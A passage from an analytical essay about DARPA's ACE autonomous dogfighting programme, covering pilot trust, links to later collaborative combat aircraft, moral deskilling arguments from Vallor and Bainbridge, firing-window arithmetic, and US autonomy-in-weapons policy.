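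Helfrich took the pilots' requests for less information as a sign of growing trust. They may have been, but they could also have been a sign of complacency, since the pilots had watched the software behave as promised thousands of times in simulation. Asking for less information is sensible only if the pilots would still notice when something went wrong. An experiment could test whether they would by giving some pilots the reduced display and others the full one, then introducing a fault.

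Shannon Pallone, who manages command systems for the US Space Force, described the opposite experience at the same event. Her team had to remove automation from one system because the battle managers could not understand how it reached its answers or explain them to their superiors. The team could put it back once they understood the reasoning. Managing a battle was these specialists' whole job, so they would probably have had more time to study a recommendation than a pilot would.

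The Air Force had set up an experimental operations unit to work out how to use CCAs, but in February 2026 it was still waiting for the aircraft. The unit therefore could not yet have measured the workload of pilots flying with its own CCAs. Helfrich expected the aircraft within a few months and large exercises within a couple of years. Pilots call being overwhelmed by incoming data "helmet fire" (Metcalfe, 2025, *Wired Wingmen*), which is a reasonable worry for someone who must also fly a fighter.

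A person would still make any decision to use lethal force, which Helfrich called a red line. Each approval takes some of the pilot's attention, and if four CCAs found targets at the same time, their requests could queue up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early* reports a broader concern raised in 2022 by Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, a research group linked to the Air & Space Forces Association. She thought the Air Force was giving too little priority to teamwork between pilots and CCAs because engineers were preoccupied with replacing the person in the cockpit. According to Helfrich, pilots were working closely with the developers by 2026, which answers part of Penney's criticism.

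### What passed from ACE to later programmes

ACE is most clearly linked to DARPA's own follow-on work. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements* says that the programme of that name, AIR, builds on the close-range methods that ACE pioneered. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025) expected ACE's lessons to inform both AIR and VENOM, the F-16 conversion programme. Search's expectation is weaker evidence than a record of what engineers reused, but VENOM did begin within ACE.

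ACE's links to CCAs are mostly through companies. Shield AI bought Heron Systems, which built Falco, in 2021 and supplied one of the agents that flew the X-62A in 2022. Some of Falco's developers probably moved to Shield AI with the purchase. RTX owns Collins Aerospace, where two researchers on the L-29 trust experiment worked. Neither connection shows that a CCA carries software or a display from ACE.

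| Later work | Documented connection to ACE | What remains undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| AIR | DARPA describes it as building on ACE | Which agents or code it reused |
| VENOM | It began as part of ACE | How much its agents owe to those on the X-62A |
| Shield AI's software on Anduril's CCA | The company supplied an ACE agent and bought Heron | Whether the CCA software includes anything from either |
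| RTX's software on General Atomics' CCA | An RTX subsidiary took part in the L-29 research | Whether the findings influenced the software or tablet |
| Air Force simulation laboratory | It combined DARPA's autonomous aircraft software with its own control methods in February 2025 | Whether the DARPA software came from ACE |

The laboratory demonstration in the last row appears in the same newsletter as Myers's article, which credits the software to DARPA without naming a programme. Companies have an incentive to make such connections sound closer than they are. SoarTech's advertising for its trust system, for example, claims more than the company's published results show.

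Some CCA engineering practices look similar to ACE's. CCAs, like the X-62A, keep the software that chooses tactics separate from the software that keeps the aircraft flying safely, and Helfrich wants to be able to update the tactics between flights. The Air Force may have learned this from ACE, but engineers could also have reached such a sensible arrangement independently.

AIR addresses the main weakness of ACE's flights, which was that the agents had unusually good information. Search explains that ACE's agents may have received fewer than 100 values describing the opponent, whereas real sensors may produce megabits of data per second. AIR's agents are supposed to work with partial and uncertain information. DARPA divides the programme into two technical areas, one for models that represent uncertainty and one for the software that chooses tactics. Unlike ACE, AIR has no separate technical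 area for pilots' trust.

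## What the new role does to skill and moral judgement

The experiments described so far lasted weeks at most, so they could not show what happens to a pilot who spends years managing battles while software does the dogfighting. Such a pilot would probably get worse at dogfighting. Some philosophers fear a more serious loss, that people who leave decisions in war to machines will become worse at judging when to kill and when to hold back.

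### Moral skill and practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, calls this loss "moral deskilling". Sociologists had used "deskilling" for what happened to machinists when factories installed automated tools that made their knowledge less valuable. Vallor applies the idea to the ethical use of force, in four steps:

1. Moral virtues are habits. A person becomes honest by repeatedly telling the truth, and learns over time whom to tell, when and how.
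2. Virtue takes skill as well as good intentions. A soldier who wants to spare civilians still has to recognise them and judge how much force is justified.
3. Soldiers acquire this skill by making such judgements repeatedly and learning from the results.
4. Machines that make the judgements take away the practice, so later soldiers will not acquire the skill.

Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, that robots might one day use force with fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers. She thinks people would still lose something valuable, just as they would if machines made every beautiful object and nobody could make one by hand. She also warns of disaster if nobody in the chain of command knows how to apply the rules of engagement to situations that their writers did not foresee.

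Vallor argues that putting a person in charge of the machine does not solve the problem, because approving or vetoing a decision takes a narrower set of skills than making it. The supervisor may have a fraction of a second to object, and may be watching dozens of machines at once. Vallor uses air combat as an example, citing the roboticist Noel Sharkey's point that satellite links are too slow for a distant operator to intervene. ACE avoids that delay by putting the pilot in or near the fight, but the pilot still needs time to react. Vallor adds that only someone with expertise in a kind of decision is qualified to overrule it, and that this expertise comes from making many such decisions.

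The later paper *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2014) discusses more fully the opposite possibility, that technology could teach people new moral skills or improve the ones they have. Vallor considers that potential rich but largely unrealised.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that soldiers also learn right from wrong outside war. If they learned it only in war, civilians would have no basis for judging an army's conduct, and most modern soldiers would see too little combat to become virtuous. He takes up one of Vallor's examples, Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American soldiers during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Thompson came from a disciplined family that denounced racism, and he had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. Hovd thinks a person with that background could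 also supervise autonomous weapons well.

This is a good reply about character, but a battle manager also has to perceive what is happening. Hovd retells a story from Paul Scharre, who served as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan, about a girl of five or six who pretended to herd goats while scouting his sniper team's position for the Taliban. The law of war made her a combatant, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her. They could see that she was a child, just as Thompson could see whom the soldiers were killing. A battle manager with the same values may see only a symbol on a display, and has to know when to doubt it. Hovd accepts that people in a new situation need practical skills and an understanding of what is going on, so the disagreement is partly about how much of that understanding a pilot can gain without having fought manually.

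*Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* accepts the importance of Vallor's question but doubts that deskilling is the right tool for analysing it. Hovd keeps the term but sees the danger in institutions. He thinks new technology is more likely to weaken an armed force's capacity to act well than to stop its members from developing a conscience.

### The hardest cases with the least practice

Thirty years before Vallor's paper, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

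A failure usually means the process is already behaving strangely, so the person taking over needs more skill than normal. But physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine control of timing and strength. Bainbridge concludes that an experienced operator may become inexperienced after a long time spent monitoring. In a dogfight, the pilot would most need to take over when the agent was losing, with the aircraft slow, turning hard and an opponent behind it, which even an expert would find difficult.

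The pilot would also have to work out what was going on. Bainbridge reports that operators about to take manual control might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing and what it would probably do next. A battle manager who looks up from a screen during a hard turn has a few seconds at most to do the same.

Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. She was writing about controlling machinery, not ethics, but her argument also applies to target selection. Suppose software easily identifies 95 of 100 aircraft and refers the other five to the pilot because they have a faulty transponder, an odd flight path or contradictory sensor data. A pilot who had identified all 100 would know what an ordinary case looks like and might notice what was wrong with an unusual one, but the battle manager would see only the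 unusual ones.

She also noted that the people then monitoring automated plants were mostly former manual operators, who relied on skills their successors would not have. ACE's first battle managers would likewise rely on skills from years of dogfighting as fighter pilots, so tests with them could look reassuring even if the next generation would struggle.

### The case for reskilling

ACE does not automate the decisions that worry Vallor most. One of her examples is an algorithm from West Point that ranks members of a terrorist network as targets. ACE's software is supposed to control how hard the aircraft turns and how much throttle it uses, while the pilot chooses the aims, targets and weapons. Most of the moral judgement in an air battle lies in those choices. Flying a perfect reversal is a valuable skill that a pilot may lose, but it is not a moral skill.

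Flying by hand may even get in the way of moral judgement. A pilot straining against several g with an opponent behind has little attention left to consider whether the fight is still worth having or whether a distant contact is an airliner. If software did the manoeuvring, the pilot could study the contact, send a drone to look at it or ask for advice. The pilot would also get more practice at choosing targets, since someone commanding four drones may face several such choices on a mission where the pilot of a lone fighter would face one.

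Vallor herself suggests something close to this, with AI showing soldiers the morally important features of a battlefield and giving them feedback on how well their habits and decisions match the standards of their profession. Software that recorded every target a battle manager accepted or rejected could support a much more thorough review than a pilot's memory of a dogfight.

This is a strong reply to the claim that automation must cause moral deskilling, but Vallor does not make that claim. She calls deskilling an empirical question that depends on context. The reply also relies on two conditions that ACE has not shown it can meet. The software has to free the pilot's attention, but the Army aviators in the previous section found their work no easier with automation, possibly because they kept monitoring it. The pilot also has to choose targets, not just approve those proposed by battle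 management software like the system Dynetics was developing. Bainbridge warned that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

### One engagement, decision by decision

Suppose a pilot is directing several drones from an F-16 flown by an agent. An unidentified aircraft appears 40 miles away, heading towards a tanker that the pilot has to protect. The F-16 and the unidentified aircraft approach each other at 1,200 miles per hour, the speed reported for the X-62A's head-on passes, so they will meet in two minutes. The pilot spends the first minute identifying the aircraft and has until it is five miles away to decide whether to fight.

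| Decision | Who makes it under ACE | Time available | Moral weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify: is it hostile? | Pilot, using what the sensors and software report | 60 seconds | Very high, because a mistake could kill civilians or allies |
| Commit: fight it, warn it off or let it go? | Pilot | 45 seconds | Very high |
| Manoeuvre: how to get into position? | Software | A fraction of a second for each command | Low for most turns, but they affect every later choice |
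| Fire: take this shot? | Pilot chooses the weapon; DARPA's description leaves the trigger unclear | 1.4 seconds for a head-on gun shot | High, though less so if nothing has changed since the pilot committed |
| Break off: stop before the opponent is destroyed? | Pilot decides whether to keep fighting, software how to leave | From a second to a minute or more | High, especially if the opponent is leaving |

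The reskilling argument is strongest for identification and commitment. A pilot who does not have to fly can spend most of nearly two minutes on them, if the drones do not need attention at the same time. But it matters whether the pilot or software interprets the sensor data. On SoarTech's display, for example, a filled triangle marked an aircraft as hostile. If software determines when to fill in the triangle, much of the moral decision has been made before the pilot starts to think about it.

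Breaking off an attack is the decision most likely to go wrong through inattention. The opponent may be damaged, or may turn for home and no longer threaten the tanker. Someone has to notice this and decide whether destroying the aircraft is still necessary. The rewards used to train the agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials gave them no incentive to stop. A pilot flying by hand would be watching the opponent, but a battle manager who trusted the agent as ACE intended might be working on something else.

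### Whether the manoeuvre decides the shot

The division of labour separates manoeuvring from the use of weapons, but the way an aircraft manoeuvres determines when it can shoot. The gun in the AlphaDogfight Trials worked between 3,000 and 500 feet. At 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, two aircraft cross that band in

2,500 / 1,760 = 1.4 seconds

An agent that approaches the opponent slowly from behind, closing at 100 feet per second, takes 25 seconds to cross the same distance if the opponent doesn't escape. The weapon and target are the same in both cases, but the second agent gives the pilot about 18 times as long to decide.

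The shorter window is too brief for real supervision. Suppose that the pilot looks at the dogfight for two seconds out of every ten, one of the patterns considered for the L-29 flights. The chance that a 1.4-second opportunity comes and goes entirely between looks is

(8 − 1.4) / 10 = 0.66

The pilot would therefore miss about two in three opportunities to fire unless an alarm sounded, and would have at most 1.4 seconds to consider the others. If the pilot approved such shots in advance, committing to the fight would in practice also mean agreeing to fire. If another aircraft then appeared behind the target, the agent's own rules about a clear line of fire would have to prevent the shot.

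So control of the manoeuvre determines much about the shot, including whether anyone has time to refuse it. It can also affect the choice to break off, because an agent that has entered a tight turning fight may be unable to leave without exposing its tail. The engineers who wrote the agent's rewards made some of these choices months earlier. Rewarding head-on hits produces shorter firing opportunities than rewarding staying behind the opponent. Engineers could train an agent to prefer shots that leave the pilot time to object, though it would probably win fewer fights.

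This weakens the claim that ACE leaves moral judgement with the pilot, but does not refute it. The pilot still decides whom to fight, and a missile fired from further away may allow more time than a gun. Frank Kendall went much further when he said he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons, which would take that decision away from the pilot.

### Dogfighting as a crucible

ACE began with dogfights partly because DARPA regarded dogfight training as "a crucible where pilot performance and trust can be refined". If this training improves pilots, automating the dogfight could remove part of the training that produces good battle managers.

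How serious that loss would be depends on what the training does. It may mainly identify people who already have the right qualities. The Economist's *Fighter aircraft will soon get AI pilots* describes simulated dogfighting as a good test of a trainee's aptitude, and an air force could replace one aptitude test with another. But the training may also create those qualities, by teaching pilots to stay calm, judge an opponent's intentions and rely on a wingman. Training that does this would be much harder to replace. DARPA's word "refined" suggests it had the second effect in mind, but its 2019 announcement cites no evidence for either.

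Dogfight training probably teaches less about the ethics of killing. Students know the opponent is a colleague, so they never have to decide whether an aircraft is hostile. The training does teach some restraint, because pilots have to give up shots that would break the safety rules. Banger's reluctance to point his aircraft at another one shows how strong that habit can become, though the rules exist to prevent collisions, not to protect enemies or civilians.

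The simplest answer is for pilots to keep training by hand. An air force that uses agents in combat need not use them in every practice fight, and air forces have kept dogfight training long after dogfights became rare. When The Economist covered the AlphaDogfight Trials, the last recorded gun duel had taken place 32 years earlier, near the end of the Iran–Iraq War. Air forces evidently think the training does more than prepare pilots for gun duels.

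Bainbridge proposed a similar remedy for plant operators, suggesting that they take manual control for a short period in each shift. Where that was impractical, they needed practice on a simulator. Operators can learn how a process generally behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to develop fast and accurate reactions. Even on a realistic simulator, they cannot rehearse a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to concentrate on general strategies. For a pilot, this might mean taking over from an agent in many different bad positions, as well as flying whole fights by hand.

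Vallor is more doubtful about simulators and questions whether they can have the "moral gravity" of real decisions. Her objection applies equally to existing fighter training, in which nobody dies if the pilot chooses the wrong target. If peacetime training has always lacked that gravity, automating the dogfight does not remove it from training. Automation could take away the experience of fighting by hand in a real war, but few modern pilots have had that experience in a close dogfight.

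Finding the flying hours may be a bigger obstacle, because they are limited and a battle manager would need many of them to learn the new job. Once software was clearly better at dogfighting, a commander might find it hard to justify hours spent practising a skill the pilot would use only if the software failed. Bainbridge also foresaw that the most reliable automation may need the greatest investment in training, because it gives people the least practice.

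It is unclear how much practice a fighter pilot would need. Bainbridge cites research in which experienced plant operators changed a setting smoothly, while inexperienced ones overshot and corrected. This shows that skill makes a difference, but not how quickly a person loses it. ACE could have helped answer the question by testing pilots' manual dogfighting before and after several months of working with an agent, but it does not appear to have done so.

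### How pilots and researchers received the role

Most published reactions from pilots are about how the agents fly, not the job of managing them. After Falco's win, Banger and Colin Price, the Navy squadron commander, welcomed help with shooting, although ACE is supposed to leave the use of weapons to the pilot. Some of the pressure to automate firing may therefore come from pilots, who know how little time they have to shoot.

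Pilots were more reluctant when they first tried directing collaborative combat aircraft, which Timothy Helfrich attributed to a wish to fly the aircraft themselves. Bainbridge gives a reason to take such reluctance seriously. She argues that skill gives people status and lets them know they could take over if necessary. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. She considers a job one of the worst kinds if it carries great responsibility but offers no chance to build the skill it requires. Fighter pilots have more status to lose than most operators, and the resistance to automatic ground collision avoidance suggests that some would object to the new role for that reason.

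Supporters of the new role have often presented it as a promotion. DARPA wrote of "elevating" pilots to mission commanders, and The Economist said that AI pilots would be "wingmen, not captains". The Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025) says that uncrewed aircraft will add to what pilots can do, and recommends keeping crewed aircraft until the end of the century. These statements address the fear that pilots will lose their jobs, but not Bainbridge's concern that people may keep their jobs and lose the ability to do the hardest part of them.

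Writers on military ethics have been more critical, though mainly of weapons that choose their own targets. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Protecting Our Warrior Ethos Tomorrow* warns that armed forces risk moral deskilling if they leave estimates of target value and casualties to software. Schwarz's *Silicon Valley Goes to War* recalls a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that relying on computers in war could end in disaster because people and computers work on such different time scales. The 1.4-second shot is a small example of that difference.

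*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons always make killing systematic, and that breaking the work into technical steps weakens people's restraint. A battle manager who routinely approves one target after another could lose restraint in this way. However, a fighter pilot already kills at a distance and through instruments, so ACE would mostly extend an existing tendency.

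### What American policy requires

The main American rule is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Designers must make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". According to a Department of Defense summary, the people who authorise or operate these weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The weapons must have proved reliable in realistic conditions.

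The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. According to an article in War on the Rocks, it bans no type of autonomous weapon, and human judgement can take place before anyone deploys the weapon. A pilot who chose a target, authorised the gun and then turned to other work might well satisfy the directive, even if the agent fired half a minute later while nobody was watching.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less by who controls the flying. ACE fits this approach because the pilot still selects the targets. But an agent's flying can leave the pilot no time to intervene, so a system might formally allow for human judgement while giving the pilot little chance to exercise it in a fight.

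Vallor gave little weight to the original 2012 directive, partly because it was due to expire after ten years. The department issued an updated version in January 2023, so that reason no longer applies, but her other reasons still do. The directive binds only the United States, and a promise of human control means less as people have less time to decide and become inclined to accept what the computer recommends.

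The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the policy within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the order to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met it, so the description above covers the 2023 version. The memorandum also says that commanders remain responsible and accountable at every level.

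Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts may be accurate, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described the present. But the doctrine suggests that pilots may not always choose the targets, which the reskilling argument depends on.

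Congress may add a requirement that bears more directly on skill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft law in June 2026 obliging the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This goes further than the directive's central sentence, which requires that weapons allow people to exercise such judgment. The department would find it difficult to meet the new requirement if personnel had no practice in exercising that judgment.

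### What ACE measured

ACE's published research covers where pilots looked, how hard they were working, how much they trusted the agent and how well they did the mission manager task. Attention and workload matter to the reskilling argument because pilots need spare attention to exercise judgement. Smith and Schnell found that workload fell and task performance rose with their attention system, which is mildly encouraging but does not show that the pilots made better moral decisions.

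ACE does not appear to have published any measure of moral judgement or of how well pilots kept their manual skills. The Test Pilot School's commandant told Prince that the school checked whether the algorithms followed "all the same rules that we hold ourselves to as human pilots", but no comparable test seems to exist for the pilot who supervises them.

Ordinary scores for task performance cannot fill the gap. Suppose that software recommends 100 targets, of which 95 are hostile and five are civilian. One pilot approves them all. Another rejects four of the five civilian aircraft but also rejects four hostile ones by mistake:

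| | Hostile aircraft approved | Civilian aircraft rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot who approves everything | 95 of 95 | 0 of 5 | 95 |
| Pilot who checks | 91 of 95 | 4 of 5 | 95 |

Both pilots score 95%, but the first would have five civilian aircraft shot down and the second only one. If the score also rewarded speed, the first pilot would rank higher.

CAE's air defence experiment came closer to a suitable test because some of its contacts were decoys. But it set an 80% threshold for attacking, so it tested only whether participants followed a rule. Vallor warns that decision trees and similar templates can replace moral reasoning even when no machine is involved. A test of judgement would have to include cases where following the rule was wrong, and record whether the pilot noticed. To detect deskilling, researchers would have to repeat the test with the same pilots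 over several years and compare them with pilots who still fought by hand.
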